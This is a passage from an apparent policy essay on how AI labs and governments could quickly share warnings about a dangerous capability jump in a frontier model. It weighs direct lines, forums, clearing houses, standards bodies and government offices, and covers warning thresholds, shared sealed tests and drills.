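That power also gives Lab A a reason to hesitate. Its lawyers may want to confirm the result before telling an agency that could block the model, and a second round of tests could take the whole weekend. The government would add its own delay, because health, commerce and intelligence officials all have a claim to lead and someone has to decide what is classified. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute took six days to tell OpenAI about a model's behavior in one of its tests. At that pace, the warning would reach Lab B three days after its launch.

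The office would also attract spies, as would a standards body with early access to every lab's models. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that such a body would quickly become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. It adds that tests of frontier models would soon produce national security secrets, which FINRA's inspections never do.

### What labs can settle beforehand

In all five designs, much of the lost time goes to decisions that people could have made months earlier.

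Each lab can name two people to answer a dedicated phone number at any hour, so that one can cover while the other is asleep or on vacation. Both need the home number of whoever can stop a launch. Startups should be on the contact list too, even if they never join a forum.

Lawyers can approve a message template with blanks for safety staff to fill in later. For this case, it might read: "We have found that models trained by [general method] can give novices serious help with [danger]. We have repeated the test [number] times and are [confidence level]. Please test any such model before release. Do not send us your results or launch dates." The last sentence protects both companies if someone later sues.

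Labs need to agree on how likely a danger must be before they send a warning. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *b* the harm a justified warning prevents and *c* the cost of a false alarm. A warning is worth sending if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means *p* must be greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If a false alarm wastes $200,000 of testing and a justified warning prevents $20 million of harm, the threshold is about 1%.

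A lab that followed this literally could send dozens of false alarms for every real one, and its rivals would stop reading its warnings. That makes each false alarm more harmful, so the threshold should be higher. Labs could agree to send a warning once a second run has confirmed the result, without waiting for outside experts. They should make the trigger specific to each danger, because two test runs mean something different in biology than in cybersecurity.

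**Shared tests.** Lab B loses hours if it has to receive, check and set up a test, and a biology test may be too dangerous to email. A neutral evaluator could install a sealed copy at each lab in advance for a few vetted staff to use. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter and eventually keeping their contents from the labs, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Labs would also need to agree beforehand on what score is worrying, or Lab B could spend Sunday disputing the result.

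A useful drill would start with an unannounced message, sent late on a Friday and marked as an exercise, that describes a harmless invented danger. The organizers would measure how long each lab took to acknowledge it, start testing and reach someone who could stop a launch. One participant should ask a rival about its launch date, to see whether the lawyer steps in.

Published exercises support the idea but don't closely match a capability jump. In 2024 CISA held two tabletop exercises, in which about 150 people from companies and governments talked through how they would respond to invented attacks on AI systems. CISA used the lessons to write the reporting playbook it published in 2025. Responding to an attack is easier in one respect than responding to a capability jump, because the company has no new product to protect by keeping quiet.

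In 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran a much larger exercise, Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic and involved many federal agencies and a dozen states. Participants were unsure which agency was in charge and who should supply what, a problem that would matter more here. COVID-19 arrived within months, before officials had fixed much of this. Labs should therefore run a second drill soon after the first to check whether anything has improved.

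### The five designs compared

The best plan for this weekend is to use several channels at once. Lab A should phone Lab B directly, because that leaves the most time for testing, and send the same message to the Forum for its other members. It should also call a government office, which has the best chance of reaching Startup C. A clearing house would be a better first choice if the description of the method were so valuable that Lab A would otherwise say nothing. A standards body would help most if Lab B ignored the warning.

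Entries marked E in the table are based mainly on a law, a court decision or the record of an existing body, and the others are based on judgment.

| Design | Speed | Legal protection | Leakage | Reach | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct line | 2 to 3 hours with advance approval | No exemption, but a bare warning is probably lawful (E) | Low, since few people know | Labs with a named contact | None |
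| Members' forum | About 2 to 21 hours (E) | A confidentiality agreement but no exemption (E) | Moderate, since six companies know | Six companies (E) | None (E) |
| Clearing house | About a day | No exemption, but rivals don't talk to each other | Hides the sender partly, but stores many secrets | Any lab that signs up | None |
| Standards body | Two days at best | Weak without a government supervisor (E) | High, if it sees every member's unreleased models | Members, and others if it chooses | High only if leaving is costly (E) |
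| Government office | Same day with a duty officer, but six days in one real case (E) | Rivals don't talk, and a Defense Production Act agreement could add a defense (E) | High, because spies would want its files | Widest in the US, weaker abroad | High but unpredictable (E) |

Some of the evidence is indirect. The estimate of the forum's speed comes from GIFCT's responses to two attacks, measured from the first shots, and the Frontier Model Forum could be faster or slower. The six-day figure comes from a British institute reporting on its own test, so it isn't a fair measure of an American office built for emergencies. The entry on a standards body's power draws on FINRA and INPO, the nuclear operators' body, each backed by a government agency. All five entries on leakage are judgments, because organizations rarely publish how often their secrets get out.
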